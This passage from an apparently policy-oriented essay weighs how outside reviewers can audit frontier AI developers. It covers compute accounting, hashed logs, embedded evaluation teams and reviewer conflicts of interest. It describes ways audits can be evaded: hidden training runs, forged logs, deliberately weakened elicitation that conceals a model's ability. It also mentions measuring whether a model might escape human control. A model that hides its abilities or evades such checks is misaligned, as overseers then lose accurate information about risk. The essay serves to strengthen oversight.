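With more time, the reviewer can look for what the developer never mentioned. METR's October assessment shows that developers will now share some of the data this requires. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes METR's description of what it saw, including benchmark scores for internal models and the computing power used for training in each domain.

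In the same assessment, METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety work and making its models more capable. Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny. The reason may have been innocent, but Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes computing allocation as one of three things to measure for the public, and the company plans to have outside evaluators monitor such figures. A developer that can cancel a check could do so to hide something, so the contract should treat a cancellation as a refusal and let the reviewer report it.

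The largest shares of the 320 days go to records, reruns and compute accounting. The reviewer does the accounting job by job, using invoices obtained directly from the suppliers. Interviews rise to 30, including at least ten with training and infrastructure staff, since someone there is very likely to know about a run as large as the one in case C. The reviewer also has time to write private test questions and test internal models at employees' desks.

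A reviewer who suspects that the developer trained a model on test questions should also search the training data. METR has asked for similar access for investigations of AI incidents. The Decoder reports that METR wants to run automated classifiers over training data, rerun the models involved and read complete transcripts.

This package would probably expose cases B and C, and it has a fair chance of exposing case A. It would miss a secret training run a tenth as large as the one in case C, unless an employee reported it. It would also miss logs that the developer forged before the reviewer arrived, because nobody outside the company has a hash of the originals.

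### A standing engagement

A permanent team can close that gap because, once it is in place, the developer can send it a hash of each day's logs. The scheduler can also report each test to the reviewer as the test starts, which makes the deception in case A much harder. The team can compare models after every update and visit desks on days it chooses. Employees also have time to see whether people who talk to the reviewer get into trouble.

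Developers have begun to accept arrangements of this length. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices, and Anthropic is also working with Accenture and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators get too little access or too few resources, or if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions. A team of six can't read everything that a company with thousands of employees produces, so most of the 320 days a year for records will go to building and checking automated searches.

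The main danger of a long engagement is that reviewers start to think like the developer's staff, or hope to join them. One member of METR's October team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had someone without the conflict review that person's work. A permanent team will face the problem more often. Rotating staff every year would help, as would a waiting period before reviewers could take a job with the developer. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for moves in both directions. Random repeat checks by a second organisation, like those in Gujarat, would also help.

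Even this package would miss a deception by two or three loyal people who worked outside the company's systems from the start and wrote nothing down. It could also miss tampering with hardware in the developer's own data centre, which only the AAL-4 methods address. It might never prove that a manager had weakened the elicitation on purpose, although the reviewer's own reruns could still uncover the model's hidden ability.

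### Is deceit the right thing to look for?

A reasonable argument against spending more on any of these tools is that METR's published reviews of Anthropic have found several honest mistakes, such as the wrong answer about the chain of thought and the miscounted survey response, but no proven deceit. Ordinary questions and better record-keeping would do more than hash commitments and undercover accounts to address faults like these, or the warnings that OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face attack.

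Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, considers verification and auditing valuable but worries that people are pursuing them too early, because AI companies rarely make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. There is also no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Proving that a developer was sincere in calling its model safe achieves little if the claim has no precise meaning.

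Distrust can also make developers less willing to invite reviewers in. While investigating the Hugging Face attack, METR was conscious that it might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and this affected its judgement calls when it drafted and edited the report. A reviewer who arrived looking for fraud would discourage developers more.

An example with invented figures shows how the disagreement depends on the relative harm of deceit and honest error. Suppose that 30 of every 100 reviews contain a serious honest error and 5 involve deceit. Suppose also that a certain sum of money could raise either the share of errors that reviewers catch from 60% to 70%, or the share of deceptions from 20% to 50%. The money would then expose either three more errors or 1.5 more deceptions per 100 reviews, so spending it on deceit is better only if the average deception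 does more than twice as much harm as the average error.

Honest errors can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is, and they can concern trivial things. But a developer has little reason to lie unless the truth would harm its interests, for example by delaying a release, so lies will tend to be about the most dangerous models. Most reviewers so far have presumed there was no deceit, which gave them little chance of finding any. The lack of proven cases is therefore weaker evidence of honesty than it looks.

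The choice is also less stark than the calculation implies, because most of the tools catch both deceit and honest mistakes. A search of the job records, for example, will find a forgotten run as readily as a hidden one. In the four-week package, only the whistleblower channel and the test through ordinary accounts exist mainly to catch deceit, and they take up 7 of the 60 days. In the longer packages, adding compute accounting raises that share to about 30%. A reviewer with little money should start with the tools that catch both, and pay for the rest when a developer is close to a threshold that would force it to delay a model, because it then has the most to gain by lying.
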